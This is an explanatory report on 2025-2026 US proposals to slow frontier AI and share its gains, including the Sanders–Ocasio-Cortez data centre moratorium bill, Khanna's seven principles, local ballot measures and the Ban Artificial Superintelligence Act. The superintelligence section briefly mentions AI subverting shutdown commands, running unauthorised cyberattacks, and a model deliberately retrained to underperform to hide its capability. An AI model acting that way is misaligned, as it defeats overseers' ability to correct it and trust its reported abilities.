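# Policy proposals for slowing frontier AI development and sharing its productivity gains

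## What would be slowed, what would be shared, and who proposes it

In 2025 and 2026, American politicians, most of them on the left, put forward bills, resolutions and policy programmes to slow frontier AI and share its gains. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. Slowing frontier AI means delaying some stage of its development or its spread through the economy. Gain sharing, as policy writers call it, means passing part of the income AI generates to workers or the public. Some of the politicians want both, while others want gain sharing but say they do not want to slow AI.

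### Four points where a brake can act

Every frontier model depends on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In training, developers pass large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The company then releases the model by selling access to it or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Employers can then build it into work such as answering customers, writing software and processing claims.

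A law can slow this sequence when companies build data centres, train stronger models, or release them, or when employers use the models to replace workers.

A halt to data centre construction, such as the moratorium now before Congress, limits the growth of compute, but existing data centres keep running and companies can still train better models on the chips they have by improving their methods. They can also build elsewhere. After the November 2026 elections, the technology journalist Casey Newton warned that laboratories can move data centres to other states or countries, "or even into space", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

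Limits on training would restrict how capable AI models become. A pause would halt the development of more capable models but leave existing ones in use. A ban on superintelligence would forbid AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Under either policy, employers could keep replacing workers with the models they already had.

A rule that applies at release might require a public authority to approve a model before customers can use it. The company could still train the model and use it internally, perhaps to help build the next one.

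Rules on workplace use affect workers most directly. A human-in-the-loop rule requires that a person take part in, review or be able to override what an AI system does. Illinois enacted laws in 2025 that forbid using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, according to the Brookings Institution report *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Such laws protect particular jobs but have little effect on how fast AI models improve.

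### Productivity, automation and displacement

Productivity is output per hour worked. Suppose ten claims handlers at an insurer each work 40 hours a week and together settle 800 claims, or two an hour each. With an AI assistant, each settles two and a half an hour, so the same 800 claims take 320 hours instead of 400. The insurer can use the same technology in three ways. It can dismiss two people and keep eight at 40 hours. It can keep all ten at 32 hours, which gives the workers the gain as free time if their weekly pay stays the same. Or it can keep all ten at 40 hours and settle 1,000 claims, if there are that many to settle.

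Automation means that a machine does a task in a worker's place, as when the system settles simple claims alone. Augmentation means that it helps the worker, as when it drafts a decision that the handler checks. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hours that follows when machines take over tasks. Augmentation can also lead to job losses, although politicians often treat it as the safe alternative to displacement. In the example, two of the ten handlers can still lose their jobs even though the assistant helps all ten. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that companies will do more with the same staff and not merely the same amount with fewer people. Brookings notes that he expects plenty of both.

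Brookings reports no consensus on how much job displacement AI has caused so far, partly because tariffs, oil prices and over-hiring during the pandemic also affect employment figures. Expectations are clearer, with 55% of business leaders and 68% of investors in 2026 surveys foreseeing less entry-level hiring. The proposals are therefore based more on forecasts than on measured losses, and much of the argument for slowing down depends on how much one trusts those forecasts.

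### The proposers

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has made the most far-reaching proposals. He introduced the moratorium bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, and has also sponsored a ban on superintelligence and a bill for a 32-hour working week. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the party's organised left wing in Congress. According to Newsroom America, he called the November 2026 election results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

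Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has proposed a long list of bills, none of which would pause AI development. His office's *AI Accountability Agenda* groups them under workers, children, civil rights, health care, data centres and wealth. One would bar employers from relying primarily on automated systems to hire, fire or promote. Another would require data centres to obtain a federal certificate of public interest by meeting energy, environmental and economic standards. A third would tax investment income at the same rate as wages for people who make more than $1 million. The certificate requirement could well slow data centre construction, though Markey presents it as protection for nearby communities.

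Unions pursue some of the same goals through contracts. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for months in 2023 and won an agreement that protects human creative work. Few workers can do the same, because just under 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Earlier Brookings research also found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionized. To share AI's gains widely, bargaining would have to cover far more workers than today's union members.

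Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, would extend it by law. He set out seven principles in a speech at Stanford University on 20 February 2026, in the text that Fox News published:

1. Humans must stay in the loop, beginning with the country's 3.5 million truck drivers, who would remain in self-driving trucks as pilots remain in aircraft.
2. Every large company must bargain with unions or elected worker representatives over new roles for displaced staff and over a share of AI's productivity gains, through higher wages, profit sharing and shorter weeks.
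3. Congress must end the tax code's bias towards machines over employees, and pay every American an annual dividend for the data they generate.
4. A Future Workforce Administration would employ people in public service and open 1,000 trade schools and technical institutes, with money from a modest wealth tax and a token tax, which is a tax on the amount of text that AI models process, where businesses use AI to displace labour.
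5. Data centres must serve the communities around them, by giving schools and libraries computing resources, creating local jobs, using renewable energy and paying their full electricity bills.
6. Congress must curb algorithms that spread hate, by withdrawing platforms' legal immunity for violent content that they amplify and by letting users connect across platforms.
7. A strong federal agency must regulate AI as others regulate nuclear energy and aviation, with mandatory third-party verification of advanced models.

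### Sanders and Khanna disagree

At the same event, Sanders called for a moratorium on AI data centres to "slow down the revolution and protect workers" while policymakers catch up (Gambino, *‘Slow this thing down’*, Guardian). Khanna opposed a moratorium and preferred to "steer" AI. He recommended Singapore's approach to data centres, which emphasises renewable energy and efficient water use. He said his programme was "not to slow innovation, but to ensure its benefits reach every American."

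Sanders and Khanna agree that a few billionaires should not collect the proceeds. They disagree about whether good rules can arrive in time without slowing AI development. Sanders thinks Congress and the public have "not a clue" how fast change is coming, so the rules will be late unless something slows the companies. Khanna gives more weight to the harm delay would do. He expects AI to help cure cancer and cut the price of housing, and he thinks the danger lies in who controls it.

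Khanna would slow some uses of AI but leave the laboratories free to keep improving it, so his slogan describes his position on building and training better than his position on release and use. Requiring a driver in every self-driving truck removes much of the saving that would lead a haulage firm to buy one. If mandatory verification had to come before release, it would delay a model for as long as the checks took.

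Khanna's position on data centres has been less clear. Angelo (2026), in *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI*, quoted him in May as saying "We are going to need data centers", though in the same interview he called the sites, as companies now run them, "extractive, predatory tools". By August he had introduced a "Data Center Bill of Rights", a House resolution that calls for a 2,500-foot buffer around homes, according to TechRadar's *A step too far?*. This type of resolution states the House's opinion and cannot become law. Later that month Axios counted him among the supporters of a data centre pause, "to varying degrees". Either he had changed his position over the summer or Axios counted strict siting rules as a partial pause.

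Sanders has also moved towards a broader halt. In a Senate speech in early December 2026, he called AI a "national emergency" and sought laws to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). At Stanford he had focused on jobs and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. By December his largest fear was that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, a danger that sharing the profits would not reduce.

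### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

In June 2026, Brookings offered a framework that sorts economic policies into four types by what they would do for workers. Khanna's principles span all four, though some fit only loosely.

| Type | Purpose | Examples | Nearest part of Khanna's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs and buy time to adjust | Human-in-the-loop laws; impact assessments before an employer automates | Drivers in self-driving trucks |
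| Steers | Influence the choices of employers and workers | Tax reform; government purchasing; routes into nursing and the building trades | An end to the tax bias towards machines |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | Unemployment insurance; wage insurance; retraining | New trade schools and technical institutes |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth | Shorter weeks; public wealth funds; guaranteed income | Profit sharing, shorter weeks and the data dividend |

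Brookings uses "brake" more narrowly than Sanders would. Its brakes slow the automation of jobs without discouraging AI development or adoption in general, so they include neither a data centre moratorium nor a ban on superintelligence. Brookings can argue more easily than Sanders that there is no need to choose between innovation and shared gains, because Sanders is asking to delay some innovation.

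### What other Democrats would support

Few leading Democrats have followed him. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*). Only one answered directly, and none endorsed a halt. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticism, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?"

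The possible candidates gave more definite answers about data centres. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna had expressed support for a pause on building them. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson opposed building them in communities that object, while the offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centres pay their own energy costs. Candidates in the 2026 midterms, who faced voters sooner, went further. Some were Republicans, including Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, who backed a one-year moratorium. Silence in such a survey is weak evidence of opposition, and the answers predate the elections. They do show that politicians take much less risk by campaigning on local electricity bills than by calling for a stop to the technology.

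### The legislative position in December 2026

By 5 December 2026, Congress had passed neither the moratorium nor the superintelligence ban, but it had passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which makes data centres easier to build. The House approved the act by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress*, a tracker of congressional votes.

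The act both shares costs and speeds construction. It directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the act, estimated that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under existing policy. That goes some way towards Khanna's fifth principle. But the act also cuts back the permitting process for power and infrastructure projects, which Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called a major boost for the AI boom. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, warned that it shortens the time for suing over projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210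 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). Lawsuits are one way opponents delay construction, so the act weakens an existing means of slowing it. Fifteen Democratic senators voted for the act, including their leader, Chuck Schumer.

States and localities have done more of what the group wants. California passed a human-in-the-loop law in 2024, and a politically mixed range of states has since enacted some form of it, Brookings found. In November 2026 voters approved dozens of local restrictions on data centres. Counts differ, with Newsroom America reporting approvals in at least 38 jurisdictions and Giella reporting that 46 of 47 measures passed.

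The same elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. By 4 December they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races uncalled (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). An early count gave them at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Will Hold Majorities in Both Chambers of Congress*). Bills that the 119th Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez will have to reintroduce the moratorium and begin again in committee.

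They will begin with better-placed allies. Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor, is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor. On 17 November, he joined other members and newly elected representatives in urging passage, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reported that in July Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, had threatened a national moratorium if the industry did not get guardrails.

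But such a large majority may not help the party's left. Michele Swers, a professor of government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small factions "wield a lot of influence" when majorities are narrow. With 260 seats, Democratic leaders can lose 42 Democratic votes and still pass a bill.

Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats, with 54 seats, would have to win over six Republicans. Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers, which in a full House means 290 votes, at least 28 more than the Democrats will have. Hashim (2026) nevertheless expected a strong law on frontier models in the first months of 2027, and thought Trump might sign it, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. The law he had in mind would require testing and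 approval of the most powerful models. He mentioned data centre moratoria only as something that "may even be on the table".

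## A moratorium on new AI data centres

To limit compute, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI products, workers' share of the gains and the data centres. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors.

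The two sponsors describe the danger a little differently. In March, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office warned of products that threaten "the future of humanity" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In June, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability" (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

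### Which sites the bill covers

The bill treats all the buildings, equipment and server racks on connected sites as one data centre if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. A developer therefore gains nothing by dividing a campus among subsidiaries. The site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

1. **Use.** Its owner or tenants use it for "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
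2. **Hardware.** Its maximum capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid that reaches or surrounds the individual components.

A rack is a cabinet of servers. AI chips sit close together and run hot, so their racks need far more power than ordinary ones and often need liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts would supply 1,000 racks of 20 kilowatts each, not counting cooling. The hardware test lets an inspector classify a large site without knowing what software it runs.

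Some sites are hard to classify, such as a 10-megawatt site that runs a popular chatbot. It is too small to meet the hardware test, but running a model counts as "operation", so coverage depends on the meaning of "at scale", which the bill does not define. The bill covers the site if scale means the number of people who use the model, but if it means the size of the site, the owner could argue that 10 megawatts is too small to count.

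A bank could build a 25-megawatt site with ordinary air-cooled racks because the site, though above the power threshold, would have neither dense racks nor liquid cooling. The moratorium would apply if the bank ran fraud-detection models there at scale. It might also apply if the bank installed one dense rack, because the text refers to the power that a site can deliver to "a single server rack".

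The moratorium would cover a liquid-cooled, 25-megawatt supercomputer for weather forecasting even if no AI model ran on it. The bill has no exemption for research, government or medicine. The sponsors could easily add one, but as written, the hardware test would stop some projects unrelated to frontier AI.

### The halt and the conditions for ending it

From the day the bill became law, work on AI data centres could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites and could not start planned ones.

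"Upgrading" is not defined either, and this may matter more than the missing definition of "at scale". Operators replace their chips every few years. If replacement counts as upgrading, the country's AI compute would shrink as the hardware wore out. If it does not, operators could put faster chips into the same buildings, and compute would keep growing up to the limit of each site's power supply.

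The halt would last until one or more laws "ensure" all of the following:

- The federal government reviews AI products and approves them before release.
- The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- Each data centre built or upgraded afterwards meets five conditions. It does not raise consumers' utility bills. It does not worsen climate change or harm the environment. The communities it affects can approve or reject it. It receives no government subsidy. It creates union jobs with strong labour standards.

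Some of these conditions are impossible to meet if read literally, because no policy prevents all job displacement and any data centre that draws on gas-fired power adds to emissions. But the bill also requires one of the new laws to expressly end the moratorium, so Congress would decide when it had done enough, and a builder could not argue in court that the conditions were already met.

Congress could also ignore the conditions and repeal the moratorium with a one-line bill, so the list is closer to a statement of intent than a binding constraint. The Senate's 60-vote threshold would offer stronger protection, because 41 senators could block repeal indefinitely.

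### Reports and enforcement

Every three months the Secretary of Energy would have to publish a report covering each AI data centre, including its financing, water and energy use, emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and jobs, and land and utility agreements. The report would also have to include certification that each site has used no public subsidy. Many existing sites would struggle to provide this because states have given data centres tax breaks. Illinois did so until Governor JB Pritzker revoked them, according to Otterbein and Thompson.

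The list leaves out how many chips a site holds and which models companies train there. The reports would give Congress a good deal of information about the effects on neighbours but very little about whether AI development was slowing.

The Secretary could check compliance by issuing subpoenas, demanding written answers and inspecting sites, and could make future permits depend on obeying the law. The bill sets no fines or prison terms.

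### The chip export ban

The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for use in AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale elsewhere. The ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those the bill asks Congress to pass. American companies could still export hardware for other uses, such as office laptops.

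Probably no country would qualify at first, so close allies would lose access to American AI chips along with rivals. To qualify, a country would need approval of AI products before release, a way of sharing AI wealth, and rules on data centres comparable to the five conditions. The export ban has no end date, so it would outlast the moratorium unless Congress repealed it too.

The sponsors say the ban would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build dangerous AI. Its more practical function is to stop American companies from moving their planned data centres abroad and filling them with the same chips.

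### How less compute would slow AI

The computation used in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run. Developers have made models more capable partly by increasing that total. Suppose a company trained its latest model on 100,000 chips in three months and wants to use four times as much computation for the next one. With 400,000 chips of the same kind, the new run would also take three months, but if a moratorium kept the company at 100,000, it would take a year.

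A moratorium would also slow research. Engineers test new methods by training small models, and with a fixed supply of chips they would have to wait longer to run these tests. Answering customers' queries uses the same chips, so if demand kept growing, AI companies would have to take chips away from research, ration access or raise prices. Higher prices would lead some employers to put off automation, so the moratorium could also delay some displacement of workers.

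The bill stops construction at half-built sites, so companies would lose capacity they had expected within months. A rule that only blocked new permits would take longer to have an effect, because builders could finish all projects already approved.

National totals for planned capacity are hard to establish, but grid requests in New York give an idea of how much a moratorium could stop. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that in May 2026 developers there were asking to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the grid, and that more than 8 gigawatts of those requests had arrived in 2025. The total is nearly 600 times the bill's 20-megawatt threshold. Much of this capacity may never be built even without a moratorium, because developers often file requests for several locations and then choose one.

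A moratorium would slow AI development but fall well short of stopping it, because companies could move existing data centres from other work to AI and keep improving their methods. Suppose that without a moratorium, every year the compute available for training triples and better methods double what each unit of compute achieves, for a sixfold annual gain. With compute frozen, only the doubling remains, and a sixfold gain takes about 2.6 years.

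These round numbers are illustrative. The real slowdown could be greater, because researchers need chips to discover better methods, or smaller, if AI tools speed up that discovery. Sanders's office promised that the bill would "slow down the development of AI" but did not estimate by how much.

Construction abroad could weaken the effect further. The export ban would block the easiest way to build abroad, but countries that make their own chips could keep building. That is why Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he would not "hand the lead in AI to China", as Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. State and local governments have no such ban, so a developer rejected by one town can try the next county.

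### New York's moratorium

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July 2026. The order pauses discretionary state environmental permits for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

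The pause applies to new and expanded sites whose applications the state had not yet accepted as complete. It does not affect local permits, and it exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The chatbot site, the bank and the weather supercomputer could all go ahead because none reaches 50 megawatts. The supercomputer would probably be exempt as a research site at any size.

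On 4 June the state legislature had passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The act would impose a one-year halt on state permits for sites with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, a threshold that the bank and the supercomputer both exceed.

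Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill. The law firm Hodgson Russ wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* that she would probably veto the bill by the end of the year. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* that the bill was on its way to her desk in early December, and that many upstate residents and environmental groups wanted her to sign it.

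Most halts elsewhere are local. Sanders's office had counted more than 100 local moratoria by March 2026. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. By July, 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict new data centres, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

### The 2026 ballot measures

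Voters began deciding the question directly in April, when Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future data centres by about two to one. Katzenberger (2026) noted in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* that a project backed by President Trump was already under way there. In June, Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, blocking at least one project that was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

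On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) sorted the results for the election site Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria. They rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed data centres. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of certain developments.

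Nine of the 40 results were non-binding advisory votes. Many of the bans apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, a threshold that *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) described as aimed at "hyperscale" sites, the very large ones that AI companies want.

Published totals differ mainly because the writers counted at different times and over different periods. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026), written on election night, includes only the results that had come in by then.

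| Published figure | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 33 measures | Restrictions that had passed or were ahead on election night, with about a dozen votes still unreported | Whalen |
| 38 measures | Those that Ballotpedia had found by September | Montminy |
| 40 of 41 | Results against data centres on 3 November | Bonatesta |
| 46 of 47 | A total that matches the November results plus six earlier votes in 2026, all against data centres | Giella |
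| 50 measures | All of 2026, including three votes due in December | Montminy |

Some places also voted on more than one measure. Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four. There were therefore fewer jurisdictions than measures, which may explain why Newsroom America reported 38 jurisdictions. Any report that 40 measures "passed" is wrong about 13 of them, which data centre opponents won by voting them down.

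Sources also classify bans differently. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) listed outright bans in five Ohio towns, while Ballotpedia counted three full bans in the state, probably because it treats a ban with even narrow exceptions as partial.

The results show intense local opposition, but they come from places where opponents were already organised. In Ballotpedia's September count, residents had put 31 of the 38 measures on the ballot by petition. Campaigners in Ohio also sought a vote on a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide, but they did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by 1 July. They now hope for a vote in November 2027.

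### What polls measure

National polls suggest that opposition extends beyond the towns with ballot measures. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll that Whalen cited found that 11% of Americans would support an AI data centre in their own community, and a Fox News poll found 70% opposed to one. Both questions were about a data centre nearby, and people who object to that may still accept more being built elsewhere in the country.

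An October poll by Bowling Green State University is a better guide to support for a moratorium. Trapnell reported that 71% of Ohioans in the poll favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Ohio has more than 200 data centres and held 21 of the 41 November votes, so its residents have heard more about the issue than most. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though they could have been on either side of the issue.

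Sanders says the opponents of data centres include conservatives, progressives and moderates. In *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, an episode of The New Yorker Radio Hour, he described them as worried about their children's jobs and their privacy, and unwilling to help companies owned by the very rich. Local campaigners more often complain about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland. This difference matters for Sanders's bill because a voter worried about electricity costs may be satisfied once data centres pay their own costs, as the new federal law on energy permitting requires, and may then see no reason to slow AI.

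### The recession objection

Data centre construction has become a large source of investment, and critics of a moratorium argue that stopping it would cause a recession. The effect depends on the size of the investment and how fast it is growing. If AI investment starts at 2% of national output and grows by half in a year, it adds one percentage point to economic growth. Holding it steady the next year would remove that point from growth. Stopping it altogether would remove 3% of the original output, minus what companies would have spent on imported chips, which count towards other countries' output.

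Those figures are again only illustrative, but they show why a sudden halt could do more damage than the industry's contribution to growth would suggest. Sanders's bill would impose a sudden halt, since it stops work on sites already under construction. Some builders and electricians could move to housing or power projects, but that would take time.

When Sanders faced this objection on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he replied that the companies "should have thought about that" before investing so heavily in a technology they admit could be dangerous, and added, "Reap what you sow" (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*). He blamed the companies but offered little to a construction worker who loses a job. The bill makes this problem worse because the halt begins at once, while the policies to protect workers come later, as a condition for ending it.

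A better defence of a moratorium is that the investment boom may end in a recession anyway. Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN that heavy investment in a new technology eventually "plateaus" and then "retrenches", and that the only question was how severe the recession would be. If he is right, stopping construction early might leave fewer unprofitable data centres and less debt to write off. But it would also make the downturn come sooner, and voters would blame the moratorium for it.

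### "But then what?"

When Rahm Emanuel asked what would follow a pause, he was mainly concerned with energy. He told Otterbein and Thompson that what matters is how the country uses the time to plan for its energy needs. He also called for permitting reform and for big technology companies to pay for grid upgrades. Congress has since acted on both proposals in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, without pausing construction.

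Sanders's federal bill lists many more tasks for a pause than New York's order does, but it doesn't assign anyone to carry them out. New York's order assigns a study to a named department, and the pause ends when the study is complete. The federal bill sets goals for product approval, jobs, shared wealth and the environment, but leaves Congress to write all the laws. The only new work it gives the Department of Energy is to report on data centres and check that their owners comply.

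The moratorium's supporters can reply that the halt would create the pressure. AI companies want to build, so they would have a reason to accept rules they now resist. But the companies could also spend their money on getting the moratorium repealed outright, which would take the same number of votes and leave them with no new rules.

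## A ban on superintelligence and a pause until rules exist

Sanders's second bill would directly restrict the training of AI models and create a department to write the rules that the moratorium bill leaves to Congress. He and Greg Casar announced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

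The bill permanently bans anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It also pauses work on a much larger class of "advanced" models until a new federal department has rules for them.

### How the pause would begin and end

The pause would cover AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Frontier laboratories easily exceed this threshold. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, a company with 100,000 chips reaches 10^25 operations in about three days, and a three-month training run uses about 30 times that many.

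A numerical threshold lets a company know before it starts training whether the law applies, but the number goes out of date. If better methods double what each unit of computation achieves every year, then in three years a model trained with an eighth of the threshold will be as capable as one trained at the threshold today, and the pause will not cover it. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sets the threshold for advanced systems ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, but lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition for Congress to approve, according to Congress Docket.

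The pause would take effect immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. The length of the pause would depend largely on the president, because ending it, unlike ending the data centre moratorium, would not require another vote in Congress. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

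Even a willing president would need time to set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of it was running by the following March, but it took over 22 existing agencies. The new department would have to recruit many of its specialists from a field where laboratories pay far more than the government does.

Existing models could stay in use because the pause applies to development. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Updates to released models are harder to classify as use or development. Companies often retrain these models to correct faults, and a strict reading of the pause could block such repairs along with improvements.

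### The department and the penalties

The new department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of experts. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, give it three main tasks:

- It would monitor frontier models "at all stages of the lifecycle" for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.
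- It would supervise the removal of those capabilities.
- It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Monitoring at all stages would cover models that a company uses internally but has not released, which a check at release would miss. Removing a model's ability to attack computer systems may be difficult, because it needs much the same skills to find and repair security flaws. To destroy a model, the department would have to make sure that every copy of its weights was deleted. That is feasible while the copies are all on one company's servers, but not after someone has published or stolen them.

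Anyone who violates or tries to circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution, in which a company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. A laboratory that secretly kept training above the threshold would therefore risk dissolution even if its model turned out to be harmless. The data centre bill, by contrast, has no fines or prison terms.

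The bill would also commit the United States to preventing superintelligence elsewhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The department would work on this with the State Department. The ban and the pause would take effect even if other countries had not agreed to them.

### Two versions of the definition

Developers could face prison, so they need to know what counts as superintelligence. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A system falls under the sponsors' definition if it meets either of two tests. The wording appears to have changed between the announcement and the bill, which Stan describes.

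| Version | Performance test | Threat test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government |
| Bill, 23 September | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

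Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also described the bill as covering AI that "exceeds" human ability. The difference matters because "match" includes human-level AI, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI) and regard as a stage before superintelligence. S. 2604, a Senate bill from July 2025, uses nearly the same phrase, "match or exceed human intelligence", to define AGI (Congress.wiki). Under the September summary, Congress would have permanently banned an AI that did most office work about as well as a typical employee.

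Raising the threshold to "exceed" still leaves open whose performance counts as human. The strongest models of late 2026 can write software, explain a medical diagnosis and summarise case law, most of which the average adult cannot do. If the standard is the average adult, a prosecutor could argue that several models already on sale are superintelligent, but probably none is if the standard is the best specialist in each field.

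### Four hard cases

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra met the summary's definition. Selling access to a model is a form of deployment, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw Astra, and the department would have supervised its destruction. Under the later wording, Astra's legality would depend on whether a court compared it with ordinary people or with experts.

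A model that outperformed every mathematician but could do nothing else would almost certainly be legal. A prosecutor could make a weak case against it from the summary's phrase "domains or tasks", since proving theorems, checking proofs and solving equations are separate tasks. But the later wording, "most" tasks, removes the doubt because these are not most tasks. The pause could still stop a company from training such a model if the training took 10^25 operations.

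The phrase "can easily be modified" extends the summary's definition to disguised models. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that meets the definition and then retrains it to give poor answers in law and medicine. If an engineer could undo the change in an afternoon, the definition would still cover the model. Without such a clause, the ban would be simple to evade. But the clause creates a problem for developers who publish a weaker model's weights, because other people may connect the model to search tools, or find a cheap way to retrain it, and get results the developer did not foresee. "Easily" sets no limit on the cost or skill involved, so the developer cannot know in advance whether publication is a crime.

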